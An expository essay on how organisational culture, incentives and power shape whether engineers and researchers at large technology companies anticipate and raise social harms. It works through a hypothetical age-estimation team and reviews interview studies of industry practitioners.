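# Organisational culture and socially responsible development in large technology companies

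## Organisational culture, anticipation of harm and the kinds of evidence

Organisational culture is the set of assumptions, values, norms and habits that members of an organisation share and pass on to newcomers. In large technology companies, small groups of engineers and researchers decide many details of products that millions of people use. Management scholars, ethicists and some of the companies' own employees have asked how much culture affects whether those groups consider the social effects of their work, and whether a company can deliberately change its culture. Sceptics reply that pay, promotion and managers' authority explain more of what engineers do than shared norms do.

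In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a large company works on software that estimates a phone user's age from how the person types and swipes, so that dating and gambling apps can turn children away. While checking errors, she finds eleven cases in which the model classified an adult with hand tremors as a child, too few to be conclusive. The launch review is in three weeks, and its form includes questions about privacy and security but none about disability. Nobody on the team has ever delayed a launch over a social concern, and she can't tell whether that is because nobody had one. She could raise the matter at the weekly meeting, mention it privately to her manager, file it as a low-priority bug, or do nothing.

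Anticipation means considering whom a technology could affect, and how, while people are still shaping it. The researcher has already done some of this. Culture could have influenced her when she looked at individual errors, where a colleague might have stopped at the average, and it could influence her now, when she has to decide whether to speak.

### Three levels of culture

The management scholar Edgar Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to survive in its surroundings and hold together. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers. Schein distinguished three levels at which an observer can study culture.

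Artifacts, the surface level of culture, are the things and behaviour that anyone can see. On the age-estimation team, an artifact might be a template for design documents that has boxes for speed, cost and accuracy but none for the people whom errors would hurt. A visitor can read the template in a minute but can't tell from it whether the team considered such a box and rejected it, or never thought of one.

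The level below artifacts is values, the reasons members give for what they do. The team might write "we build for everyone" on its internal page. Members may believe it, but Schein warned that stated values are often ideals or rationalisations of what people have already done.

Assumptions are the bottom level, and members no longer notice them. The team may take it for granted that a model with higher average accuracy is a better model, or that any fault can wait for the next update. Schein thought most assumptions begin as values. Suppose an early engineer argues for shipping fast and fixing problems later. The product succeeds, the team does the same again, and after some years nobody argues for the practice because nobody sees an alternative. According to Schein, observers can tell they have reached an assumption when people refuse to discuss it, or treat whoever brings it up as ignorant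 or insane. If the researcher asks whether the launch should go ahead at all and gets blank looks, she has learned more about her team's culture than she could from its web page.

On this account, a questionnaire about values measures only the middle level of culture. Schein recommended studying how a group socialises newcomers and how it handled past crises, and interviewing its founders and leaders. Even then, he held, assumptions emerge only when an insider and an outsider work together on what puzzles the outsider.

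The reason a habit persists also affects how hard it is to change. A group will drop a habit that solves a problem when it stops working, but members will go on indefinitely repeating one that spares them anxiety, because nobody wants to find out whether the danger is still there. A team whose founder once humiliated someone for delaying a launch may keep quiet for years after the founder has left. To change such a habit, someone has to find the source of the fear and show that it has gone, or offer another protection against it. Schein concluded that interventions will be easy if they fit a group's assumptions and very difficult if they clash with them. He proposed this as a theory and asked for studies of many organisations to find out whether it was useful.

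Schein also insisted that a culture belongs to an identifiable group with enough shared history to have solved problems together and taken in new members. A company with tens of thousands of employees contains many such groups. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023), written from inside Google, describes large technology companies as networks of largely autonomous teams whose norms can differ widely. *Implementing Responsible Innovation*, a 2024 preprint on UK university research, points the same way. Drawing on fourteen interviews and two project case studies, it found that the research programme, a layer between the single project and the university, strongly influenced how projects took up social questions. Its authors belonged to the programme they were studying and wanted to strengthen that work, and findings from universities may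 not apply to companies. Still, "Google's culture" may be too broad a unit to explain what one team notices.

### Ethical culture, hard controls and soft controls

Ethical culture is the part of organisational culture, formal and informal, that supports or discourages ethical conduct. Scholars don't agree on a more exact definition. Roy, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Culture in Organizations*, reviewed eighty-nine works and found that researchers often wrote their own. They also distinguish ethical climate, which is employees' shared perception of what the right thing to do is, from ethical culture, which concerns whether the conditions for doing it are in place. For example, everyone on the age-estimation team might agree that locking disabled adults out of an app is wrong (ethical climate) but lack the time, forum or backing to say so (ethical culture).

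Those conditions come in two forms. Hard controls are written rules, reviews and training. Lange and colleagues list codes of conduct, courses on privacy and whistleblowing, and the boards at Google that assess projects against the company's AI principles. Soft controls are unwritten expectations, beliefs and examples. In the invented case, the launch review is a hard control, and the shared understanding that everybody passes it is a soft one. Tightening the review may have little effect if people still expect everybody to pass.

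It is difficult to decide whether incentives are part of culture, and the meaning of the sceptics' objection depends on the answer. An influential 1998 definition by Linda Treviño and colleagues, quoted by Roy and colleagues, counts reward systems as part of ethical culture, alongside rules and norms. On that definition, a promotion scheme that favours people who launch products is itself culture, so it makes no sense to ask whether culture or incentives matter more. Testing that question requires treating pay, promotion and authority as separate from shared norms. The two explanations then lead to different predictions. If the researcher keeps quiet because of norms, she should become more likely to speak once a respected colleague starts raising such concerns openly, even though her own prospects haven't changed. If she keeps quiet because of incentives, the colleague's example will have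 little effect until a delay does less harm to her prospects. In practice, norms and incentives will be hard to separate, since people learn what a company expects partly by watching whom it promotes.

### Responsible innovation and the Collingridge dilemma

Responsible innovation developed mainly around publicly funded science. The version that Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out in 2013 has four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Anticipation means exploring what might happen without claiming to predict it. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own aims and assumptions; the age-estimation team might ask why it wants to infer age from hand movements at all. Inclusion brings in people from outside, here perhaps adults with Parkinson's disease. Responsiveness is the capacity to change the technology or its direction based on what people have learned.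 A team could do the other three parts well but fail at responsiveness if it understood the problem with tremors and launched on schedule anyway.

The emphasis on thinking early responds to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The researcher with her eleven cases is at the early stage. In two years she might have a hundred thousand complaints, but by then banks and game studios would have built products on the company's age estimates.

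Anticipation is meant to supply some of the foresight missing in the early half of the dilemma. Collingridge put more weight on staying able to correct mistakes. As Genus and Stirling recount, he recommended choosing technologies that people can alter later, keeping several options open, and preferring designs that still work tolerably despite errors. For the age-estimation team, that might mean giving every user a second way to prove their age, which would help people with tremors even if nobody had considered them in advance.

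The late half of the dilemma, the loss of control, is somewhat less severe for software. A company that runs a product on its own servers can watch how people use it and change it the same week, so it can have knowledge and control at the same time. But an update doesn't undo harm that people have already suffered, other firms may depend on the old behaviour, and a company can't recall a model once it has let anyone download it. Some methods are meant for the period between the early and late stages. In midstream modulation, for example, a social scientist working inside a technical team regularly discusses decisions with the people making them.

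Genus and Stirling also criticise responsible innovation itself, on grounds close to the sceptics' view of culture. They argue that its advocates write at length about learning and mutual adjustment but provide little for dealing with power or holding anyone to account. In the invented case, their criticism implies that a thoughtful discussion within the team achieves nothing if the vice-president who controls the launch date never hears about it, or hears and has no reason to care.

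### What it would take to show that culture is a lever

Lange and colleagues call shaping the norms of engineering teams a "crucial lever" for responsible innovation. They argue that law lags behind technology, so engineers often work without clear rules to guide them; that teams frame problems and choose solutions before executives see them; and that review boards mostly act late, after the main choices have been made. They conclude that a company must also work on its teams' norms, and they describe a programme of more than fifty workshops at Google intended to do this. They present a conceptual case and say they are not testing whether the workshops succeed.

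Calling culture a "lever" implies three claims: that culture affects the anticipation of harm, that an intervention can change culture, and that changes in anticipation alter what a company builds. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

To show that culture affects anticipation, researchers need to measure the two independently. If engineers rate their team's norms and their own foresight in the same questionnaire, a generally contented engineer will rate both highly. Better evidence would come from comparing whole teams, with outside observers recording which possible harms each team identified in comparable work. Roy and colleagues ask for group-level data and for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. The order of events matters because a team could come to value looking for problems after catching a serious one. People also choose their teams,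 so a team may have careful engineers because it attracted them, not because its culture made them careful.

Testing whether an intervention can change culture requires measurements before and after, and a comparison with similar teams that did not receive it. Enthusiasm at the end of a workshop is weak evidence, since participants may only be reporting that they enjoyed it. Schein defines culture as what a group teaches its newcomers, so a stricter test is whether engineers who join six months after the workshop have picked up the new habit.

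Evidence that products change when teams anticipate harm differently has to come from the products and the records behind them, such as successive versions of design documents, features that a team altered or dropped, and launches that it postponed. Researchers would also need some idea of what the team would have built otherwise, because engineers change designs constantly and a team may credit an ethics discussion with a change it was already going to make because of cost. A team can also record a concern in a document and still ship the same product.

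Few people could test the whole chain from workshop to product at once, because the expected effect is so small. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a workshop shifts a team's culture by 0.3 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of culture moves anticipation by 0.4, and that each standard deviation of anticipation moves some measure of the product by 0.3. If the workshop affects the product only through this chain, it moves that measure by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.036 standard deviations. A trial with the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 12,000 teams in each arm, compared with about 175 to detect the shift in culture alone. Studies are therefore likely to test the links separately, and a good result for one link is only weak evidence for the next.

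### What researchers have studied so far

The fullest review of research inside companies is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which covers 161 peer-reviewed empirical studies of industry practitioners. Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science and other databases, and followed citations until no new relevant papers appeared. The field is young, and they found two papers from 2019 compared with 49 from 2024. Their search ended in August 2025.

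Their counts of methods overlap, because some studies used more than one.

| Method | Papers using it | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 participants on average |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 respondents on average, with wide variation |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 participants on average |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

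About two-thirds of the studies rely at least partly on interviews with practitioners. Interviews are a good way to learn how engineers understand their situation, and nearly all the papers mention weak organisational support for responsible AI. But a single interview cannot show a culture changing, and it relies on the engineer's account of what happened to the product. Only two of the 161 papers report experiments, so claims about deliberate change have had very little direct testing in this literature.

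The review has its own limits. Deng and colleagues excluded studies confined to universities or the public sector, and studies of general software practice unrelated to AI, so the review misses some work on culture that bears on technology companies. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had earlier published papers that met the criteria for inclusion. Participants were mostly Western, but it is unclear how many were American. According to one passage, 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) included participants from the United States, but according to another, the American share was 38.42%. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Researchers also repeatedly studied the same few roles, chiefly machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers. Executives, lawyers and procurement staff appear much less often, which is a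 serious gap for readers who suspect that power matters more than norms.

Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as models that score or classify people, and few deal with generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the findings apply to it. They call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may produce different organisational pressures. They want researchers to follow teams over long periods or work within them, but say access to practitioners is a significant constraint.

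## Theories of how shared norms affect what engineers consider

Lange and colleagues at Google assume, without defending the claim, that because law gives engineers too little guidance, technology companies have a responsibility to consider the social settings in which people will use their products. Their case for meeting that responsibility by changing team norms depends on four premises: law lags behind technology, autonomous teams make the early choices, reviews come late, and training individuals doesn't change a group.

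### How well the premises hold

According to Lange and colleagues, engineers can lack legal guidance because no law covers a new technology, or because the law is so general that they have to work out what it means for their product. The first gap has narrowed since they wrote, for instance with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The second can persist even as legislators pass more laws, and it gives engineers some influence. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, cites a study of mainly North American developers who used the EU's data protection regulation as an opportunity to shape how their companies interpreted "the spirit of the law".

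Companies may also be partly responsible for the law's lag. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) report routinely hearing people at Silicon Valley ethics events describe ethics as the self-regulation that companies needed to stave off government regulation. If companies use their ethics programmes to keep the law weak, its weakness is a poor reason to rely on those programmes.

The evidence that Lange and colleagues cite for team autonomy comes from research on innovation. One study found that small operational groups at a Swedish software company often innovated, and another found that autonomous teams did better on projects with novel technology. These findings concern how well teams innovate, not who decides whether a product should exist. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) offers more direct support, arguing that developers usually have the most ethical influence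 when they turn a task into working software. Its example is a team asked to keep birds off a property. The team could choose netting, noise or poison, for example, and these methods differ in how much they harm the birds.

A team may have wide freedom over how to build something but little say in whether to build it. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), a blog post based on its author's own experience, describes ethics guidelines that come into use long after a senior manager has decided to build a system for a certain customer. The age-estimation team from the earlier example could probably add a second way for users to prove their age, but it probably couldn't stop the company from selling the software to gambling apps.

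The same post supports the premise that reviews come late, but the problem it describes also affects workshops. Lange and colleagues hold theirs mostly in the early stages of a team's work, before a review board would act, but even a workshop in a project's first month can come after an executive has signed the contract. Late reviews can also influence early choices. If engineers expect a board to ask about disabled users and to block products that fail them, they have a reason to test in the first month whether people with tremors can use the product.

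Lange and colleagues argue that a course may change one engineer's beliefs without enabling her to convince anyone else. She may lack a vocabulary that her colleagues share, or fear that the discussion will stall the project. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, in *Does ACM Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making*, tested whether asking people to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, changes their decisions. This light form of individual instruction had no observable effect among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The result is a reason to doubt codes, but longer courses might do better, and the experiment did not test whether working with whole teams would change decisions when a code does not.

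Taken together, the premises hold best for decisions about design within a project that the company has already approved.

### Role definition

One way team norms could change what an engineer notices or says is through role definition, meaning people's shared understanding of what belongs to the job. The researcher with the eleven misclassified adults would treat those cases as noise if she thought her job was to raise average accuracy, but as a result worth reporting if she thought it included finding out whom the errors hurt. Lange and colleagues want what they call a role obligation shift, after which engineers no longer regard ethics as something that "falls outside of the job description".

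In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied how such boundaries work in teams. They recruited three teams, sixteen people in all, from two multinational companies and one activist group. Each team played a card game about what could go wrong with automated products, and the researchers then interviewed fifteen of the players about how ethics discussions usually went. One engineer said ethical questions weren't his job, because a specialist committee and a particular colleague dealt with them. Others on the company teams thought this division of labour was a problem.

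Participants also described concerns that colleagues treated as out of scope, such as the climate effects of large language models. People can call a concern out of scope without showing that it is wrong. Formal controls can strengthen this boundary. One participant said her company's internal ethics tools focused on narrow questions, such as the use of protected demographic data, and less on effects on society. In the invented case, a launch form with questions about privacy and security may similarly lead engineers to see disability as someone else's responsibility.

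Interviews with 40 developers, reported in *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), suggest that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. *Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on existing studies of developers, argues that developers feel responsible for more than their formal role but lack a community that could scrutinise their choices. Both can be true if engineers feel responsible in general but don't recognise which of their everyday decisions that responsibility applies to.

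Developers' role is changing as AI systems write more of the code. In an interview with bidt, a German research institute, Jan Gogoll argues that coding assistants make developers' ethical responsibility more important, because the assistants don't understand the social setting in which the code will run. A team could instead treat whatever the assistant didn't flag as outside the team's job.

### Pluralistic ignorance and the fear of speaking up

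An engineer who notices a possible harm must still decide whether to mention it. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people hide a view because they wrongly think few others share it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* recounts that social scientists have known since the early twentieth century that communities can maintain norms most members privately reject. This is hard to detect because the people who could reveal it keep quiet.

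A shared norm can persist because people judge their colleagues' opinions from what those colleagues express. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes a simulation in which about 70% of people privately lean one way, but each person estimates general opinion from the views that eight neighbours express. A participant in *Power and Play* told Widder and colleagues how hard it was to question a new technology at a large company meeting while co-workers filled the screen with approving emojis. Such meetings can give a similarly poor sample of opinion because people with doubts don't usually post emojis to express them.

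Fear of speaking up also produces silence, but through a separate mechanism. Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. An engineer may know that most of her colleagues agree with her and still expect, perhaps correctly, that her manager will punish her for saying so.

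Several participants in *Power and Play* felt freer in the game than at work. One mentioned that her boss wasn't there, and another that nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. A woman whose colleagues had called her too negative was trying to save her disagreements for the matters she cared about most. By contrast, members of the one company team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. The study shows that these pressures exist, but it included too few teams to show how common they are.

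Psychological safety also differs from friendliness. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns in software work and interviewed 21 of them. Some said a friendly boss made it harder to object. One found objecting easier when he worked remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

### A worked example: seven of ten colleagues

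Seven people on a team of ten might privately want to discuss the harms their product could do. If each of them thinks only two others want this, and will speak only if they think at least five others do, nobody speaks. The silence then seems to confirm what they believed.

An anonymous poll then shows that seven of the ten want the discussion. Each of the seven learns that six others agree with her, which is more than five, so all seven speak. The poll only corrects a mistake about colleagues; it doesn't change anyone's values or make speaking less risky.

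Now suppose that speaking up endangers promotion, and each of the seven will take the risk only if at least eight others agree. The poll gives the same result, but each of them has only six others who agree, so all seven stay silent. More accurate information can't help here, because too few people agree for any of them to take the risk.

Suppose a person speaks once she believes that a certain number of others agree with her. An accurate poll replaces her estimate of how many agree with the true number, so it ends her silence only if the number she requires is more than she had estimated but no more than the true number. In this team, that means she requires three, four, five or six. If she required fewer, she would have spoken already, and if she required more, she would stay silent even after the poll.

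Members of the invented team think about 22% of their colleagues agree with them, when 67% do. Real misperceptions may be smaller. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared 4,609 respondents' own views on five workplace questions with their estimates of what most employees thought. For four of the questions, the average difference was 0.35 points or less on a four-point scale. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers in Hungary, found that working teachers underestimated how accepting other teachers were. Their error was much smaller than that of the other groups in the study, perhaps because they knew their colleagues.

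Correcting people's misperceptions of what others believe may also have less effect than the size of the error would suggest. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, studied 3,653 adults in eleven countries. Participants underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. When the researchers told people the true figures, believers became at most slightly more willing to express their opinion. The effect size was 0.05, and its 90% credible interval included zero.

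A poll of ten colleagues might have more effect than a national average, because those colleagues will be at the next meeting and the average describes strangers. Prentice and Paluck, in *Engineering social change using social norms*, argue that interventions on norms depend on group processes, even when they are simple messages to individuals. If so, a team that sees the result together and discusses it may change more than one whose members each read it in an email. Whether this happens in engineering teams is an open question.

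### Incentives, ownership and power

The rival view is that engineers' conduct depends mainly on what the company rewards, who owns it and who can overrule whom. Metcalf and colleagues combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people at large technology companies who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. Interviewees said companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and user engagement. When ethics staff met, they nearly always ended up discussing how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual performance reviews. Pressure from investors, who also fill most board seats, often undermined people who wanted to put ethics first.

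Metcalf and colleagues also identified three beliefs that sustain this arrangement. Meritocracy is the belief that the industry's talented people are fit to judge any problem, including social ones. Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes, which turns ethics into a checklist. Market fundamentalism is the belief that markets reward the best products, which in practice means ethics must not reduce profit. Metcalf and colleagues worry that companies will absorb ethics work into these beliefs and carry on as before.

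Their criticism predates Lange and colleagues' paper but partly applies to it, since the Google workshops also rely on engineers to imagine and weigh the harms. But the three beliefs are also culture in Schein's sense, because people in the industry share them and rarely question them. So *Owning Ethics* is compatible with the idea that shared beliefs affect conduct. It casts doubt on whether anyone can change those beliefs one team at a time while investors and markets keep rewarding them.

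In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues put more weight on power. One engineer they interviewed had to write software that rounded down the location of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Survey respondents said having a family to support, or needing the money, made it harder to act on a concern. One interviewee said engineers whose visas depend on having a job may have to take whatever work is available. By contrast, an engineer's report of a fault in crane-safety software led to an immediate investigation because his employer already feared accidents.

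Wong describes a similar case in which Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, learned in or before 2018 that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families. She and a co-worker drafted a letter refusing to help the client. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive in effect told them to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work. Wong concludes that tools for individual designers aren't enough, and that reformers should also work on company processes, communities of allies, industry standards and law.

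These cases show that awareness and a sympathetic team are not always enough, but they don't show that norms matter little in general. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their sample leaves out engineers whose idea of the job kept them from noticing ethical problems. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked at a very large technology company at the time. Widder and colleagues also list workplace culture, alongside incentives and financial or visa insecurity, among the limits on what people could do.

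### Decoupling

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed the idea in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then shield everyday work from those structures when the two conflict. The age-estimation company would show the first kind of gap if it published a commitment to disabled users but its teams never tested the product with them. It would show the second if every team ran the required test, but on so few people that the test couldn't detect the problem with tremors.

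Metcalf and colleagues suggest that technology companies might be prone to decoupling because they copy what they can see of one another. They see scandals and published principles but seldom hear about products that a competitor quietly dropped. Following a procedure faithfully can also hide danger. Metcalf and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that NASA's engineers and managers had developed risk procedures that let them carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong.

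Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), who interviewed AI ethics workers, distinguish between what companies say about ethics and what they do. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, separate espoused values, which appear on a company's website, from enacted values, which guide its decisions. They conclude from 30 interviews at five British technology businesses that enacted values can support moral conduct. Their evidence consists of employees' accounts of firms that had agreed to take part, so it can't establish whether values or rewards produced the conduct.

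Both theories can explain decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, so finding one doesn't show which theory is right. If incentives dominate, a company gains public approval from its policy and avoids the burden of following it. If norms dominate, the policy has changed the company's artifacts and stated values but not its underlying assumptions.

### How norms and incentives shape each other

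One reply to the structural critique is that norms and incentives shape each other. Engineers learn what the company wants from who gets promoted, but managers bring their own ideas of good engineering to those promotion decisions. The Google programme addresses both norms and incentives by having teams turn their discussions into objectives that they can write into product requirements and formal performance goals.

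Shared norms can also give engineers power. An engineer interviewed for *It's about power* thought management might concede if it expected to lose a large share of its employees. In the team of ten, a manager can easily deny promotion to one troublesome engineer but would find it awkward to deny it to seven. Once the seven realise this, they may be willing to speak with fewer than eight supporters.

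Even if their thresholds don't move by themselves, the example shows how the two causes can depend on each other:

| | Speaking endangers promotion (each needs eight others) | Speaking is safe (each needs five others) |
|---|---|---|
| Each believes two others agree | All silent | All silent |
| Each knows six others agree | All silent | All seven speak |

Starting from the top left, this team needs both the poll and a change that makes speaking safe. A researcher who only ran the poll would wrongly conclude that beliefs about colleagues don't matter, and one who only made speaking safe would wrongly conclude that incentives don't matter.

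Formal rules and norms can reinforce each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Shifting Social Norms Help Mitigate Climate Change?* summarises a review's argument that changed norms can increase adherence to laws. In some groups, a rule may have to come first. The association's *Convention Coverage* reports an experiment by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues at a student eating club that had never required its guests to read a pledge about sexual consent. A legalistic definition of consent influenced students more than a message about norms did. Paluck suggested that some normative messages may be too strong for an institution that has never considered the idea. An engineering team that has never discussed harm might likewise respond better to a required question on a form than to an appeal to shared values.

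### What would tell the theories apart

If norms and incentives affect each other, researchers can learn little from finding that both correlate with good conduct. They need cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. A company could randomly assign similar teams to four groups. One would get an anonymous poll about willingness to discuss harms, another a guarantee that well-documented delays won't count against anyone's promotion, a third both, and the last neither. If mistaken beliefs are the main obstacle, the poll should work without the guarantee. If incentives are, the guarantee should work and the poll should add little. If the obstacles interact as in the table, the poll and guarantee together should achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

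Reorganisations offer a rougher test, because a team sometimes keeps its members but moves under an executive who rewards different things. If norms influence engineers independently of rewards, the team should keep looking for harms for some time and teach newcomers to do the same. If the habit depended on rewards, it should fade around the next performance reviews. The comparison is imperfect because a new executive also brings new values and may replace people.

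To test the claim about power, researchers need records of what companies decided, because engineers can speak freely and still be overruled. They could compare concerns that had equally strong support from a team but would cost the company different amounts of revenue to act on. If team norms determine what a company builds, strongly supported concerns should lead to changes even when they are expensive. If power and incentives determine it, changes should mostly address problems like the crane fault, which the company already wanted to fix, and should be rare when a concern threatens a contract like the one Francine objected to.

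## Interviews with industry researchers and engineers

Outsiders rarely see companies' records of their decisions, so most studies rely on what employees say. Most of the employees they have interviewed work on product teams. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) instead interviewed computing researchers, who work for a company but also publish papers, about the harm their work might do. All three also worked on the 2026 review of responsible AI research, so that review isn't an independent check on their findings.

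Between June and August 2023, the interviewers held hour-long video sessions with 25 researchers from 12 companies, ten of which had 25,000 or more employees. Two of the 25 had since become professors. The interviewers asked each person to define societal impact and describe what their team had done about it. They also used the sessions to develop an impact assessment template, which took up more of the hour as the study went on, so later participants had less time to describe their working conditions. The interviewers found participants through personal contacts, company mailing lists and referrals. Seven of the 25 worked on responsible AI or accessibility, so the group had probably thought about social effects more than most of their colleagues.

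Deng and colleagues concluded that four factors influence whether industry researchers consider societal impact: their relationship with product teams, a culture that puts innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact is, and a lack of procedures and support.

### Distance from product teams

Many of the researchers believed that their work affects society only once it becomes part of a product, so they had little reason to think about harm before a product team adopted it. One said discussions of harm usually began when a project was turning into a product feature, and "otherwise we somehow feel like this conversation can wait". Another, who worked on faster graphics rendering, saw no need to think about society at all, because the results were tools for other researchers.

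Researchers may not know what is happening to their work by the time a product team adopts it. An accessibility researcher described non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company, which kept researchers from learning whether a product would use their work. A researcher whose work fed into a recommendation system felt out of touch with it once the product team took over, and wanted to sit in on early meetings to point out possible harms.

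This resembles the Collingridge dilemma inside a single company. Researchers have the most control over their work before anyone knows how the company will use it, and once the use is clear, another team has control. The company could ease this by inviting researchers to the product meetings. Changing the research team's norms wouldn't be enough, because the non-disclosure agreements would still apply.

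At least seven of the 25 participants thought that product teams should bear the main responsibility for harm. But product teams may not know what the researchers know. One participant had worked on models that write descriptions of images. To meet a quarterly goal, the product team built the models into new features before the researchers had published their paper on the models' limitations. This researcher said that product teams generally don't read such papers anyway. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 literature review, lists organisational culture and modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that different people build, as two of four common barriers to responsible AI.

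Even researchers who did think about harm often considered only existing customers and intended users. The invented age-estimation company's customers are dating and gambling apps. A researcher who thought only about these customers might ask whether the software was fast and cheap enough, but never consider the disabled adults the apps would turn away.

### A culture of innovation and speed

A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had considered that people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but never told the team. The manager was enthusiastic about the project, and the researcher told Deng and colleagues, "I don't want to be a buzz killer". The researcher had anticipated the harm, but the culture kept anyone else from considering it. The researcher also felt pressure to prove that the work was valuable to the company by improving its product. The account therefore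 supports both theories of why people stay silent, the norm of enthusiasm and a newcomer's wish for a good reputation.

Another participant said that they and their colleagues had become less willing to tell managers about possible harms because the company had laid off AI ethics researchers. The company may have had other reasons for the layoffs, but the effect depended on how the remaining staff interpreted them. If Schein is right that habits persist when they spare people anxiety, staff could stay silent long after it has become safe to speak up.

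Culture can also affect what people notice. One researcher said the prevailing story at work was about the great things the company would contribute to the world. Researchers therefore tended to see their own projects through "rose-tinted glasses", and felt pressure from their peers to show that their research fitted the company's mission. Making it safer to speak up would change little for people in this position, because they have no concerns to raise.

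In other cases people noticed a problem and raised it, but lacked the time or authority to deal with it. One research team had built a computer vision model that treated gender as binary. The team didn't feel comfortable releasing it without addressing this, but a product manager pressed them to get it out quickly. Deng and colleagues don't report what the team eventually released. At another company, developers disregarded the research group's guidelines when they added facial recognition to tools for the company's own workers. The developers reported to a general manager outside research, a participant said, so "they can basically ignore us". Nine of the 25 participants described colleagues overlooking advice about harm.

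The problems grouped here under culture differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to change them. A respected colleague's example might have helped the junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm, but it would probably have done little for the team with the vision model, whose members already agreed with one another. Deng and colleagues trace many of the difficulties to business incentives that favour existing customers, larger groups of consumers and wealthier markets. They think that addressing these will require changing both the culture of innovation and the balance of power between technology workers and their leaders.

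### Confusion about societal impact

Of the 25 researchers, 23 confused the later effects of their research on society with research integrity or the protection of human subjects. Research integrity covers matters such as fraud and the honest reporting of limitations, and the protection of human subjects covers the people who take part in a study, including the safety of their data. Neither covers people who might be harmed later when someone uses the results. Even if the age-estimation team obtained consent from every volunteer, stored their data securely and published accurate error rates, its software would still lock out adults with tremors.

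When asked for an example of assessing harm to society, one interviewee described how the team had protected the privacy of study participants outside the United States. After the interviewers explained that protecting study participants is different from assessing harm to society, the interviewee realised that the team had been confusing the two in its project meetings. People at different levels of seniority made this mistake, including some who worked in sociology and responsible AI.

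One likely cause is the ethics procedure that researchers know best, which is review by an institutional review board. These boards check research on people, but they deliberately leave out the effects that findings might have on society, and the law often requires them to. A researcher who learned about ethics by filling in a board's forms could easily conclude that the forms cover everything. If so, this obstacle comes before any fear of speaking up, because the team sincerely believes it has dealt with the ethical questions. Better incentives alone wouldn't correct that belief.

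Some participants thought their field was exempt, including theorists, people whose research was meant to do good, and people in heavily regulated areas. A computational biologist could think of only one possible harm, biological weapons, and expected the government to notice anyone who tried to make them. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on its security engineers and lawyers. Both had mentioned only malicious misuse, but when they worked through the draft template, they also identified accidental misuses and agreed that these were worth assessing.

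These two researchers' pay and managers stayed the same during that hour, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the accidental misuses earlier because nobody had prompted them. They still might not have raised the misuses at work. The interviewers plainly wanted to hear about harm and had no influence over the researchers' careers.

A prompt can also come from the work itself. *Bright and Dark Imagining*, a qualitative study by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, found that surprises during development led people who create AI to imagine future consequences. The eleven misclassified adults in the invented case are such a surprise, but only if someone looks at individual errors.

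### Missing procedures

One participant's team held scheduled brainstorming sessions about its research, which often produced formal documents on a project's possible benefits. Possible harms came up only when somebody happened to mention them in a meeting, and the team returned to them only if somebody mentioned them again. Anticipating harms in such a team depends on individuals raising the subject unasked, which was especially hard for the junior staff whom Deng and colleagues interviewed.

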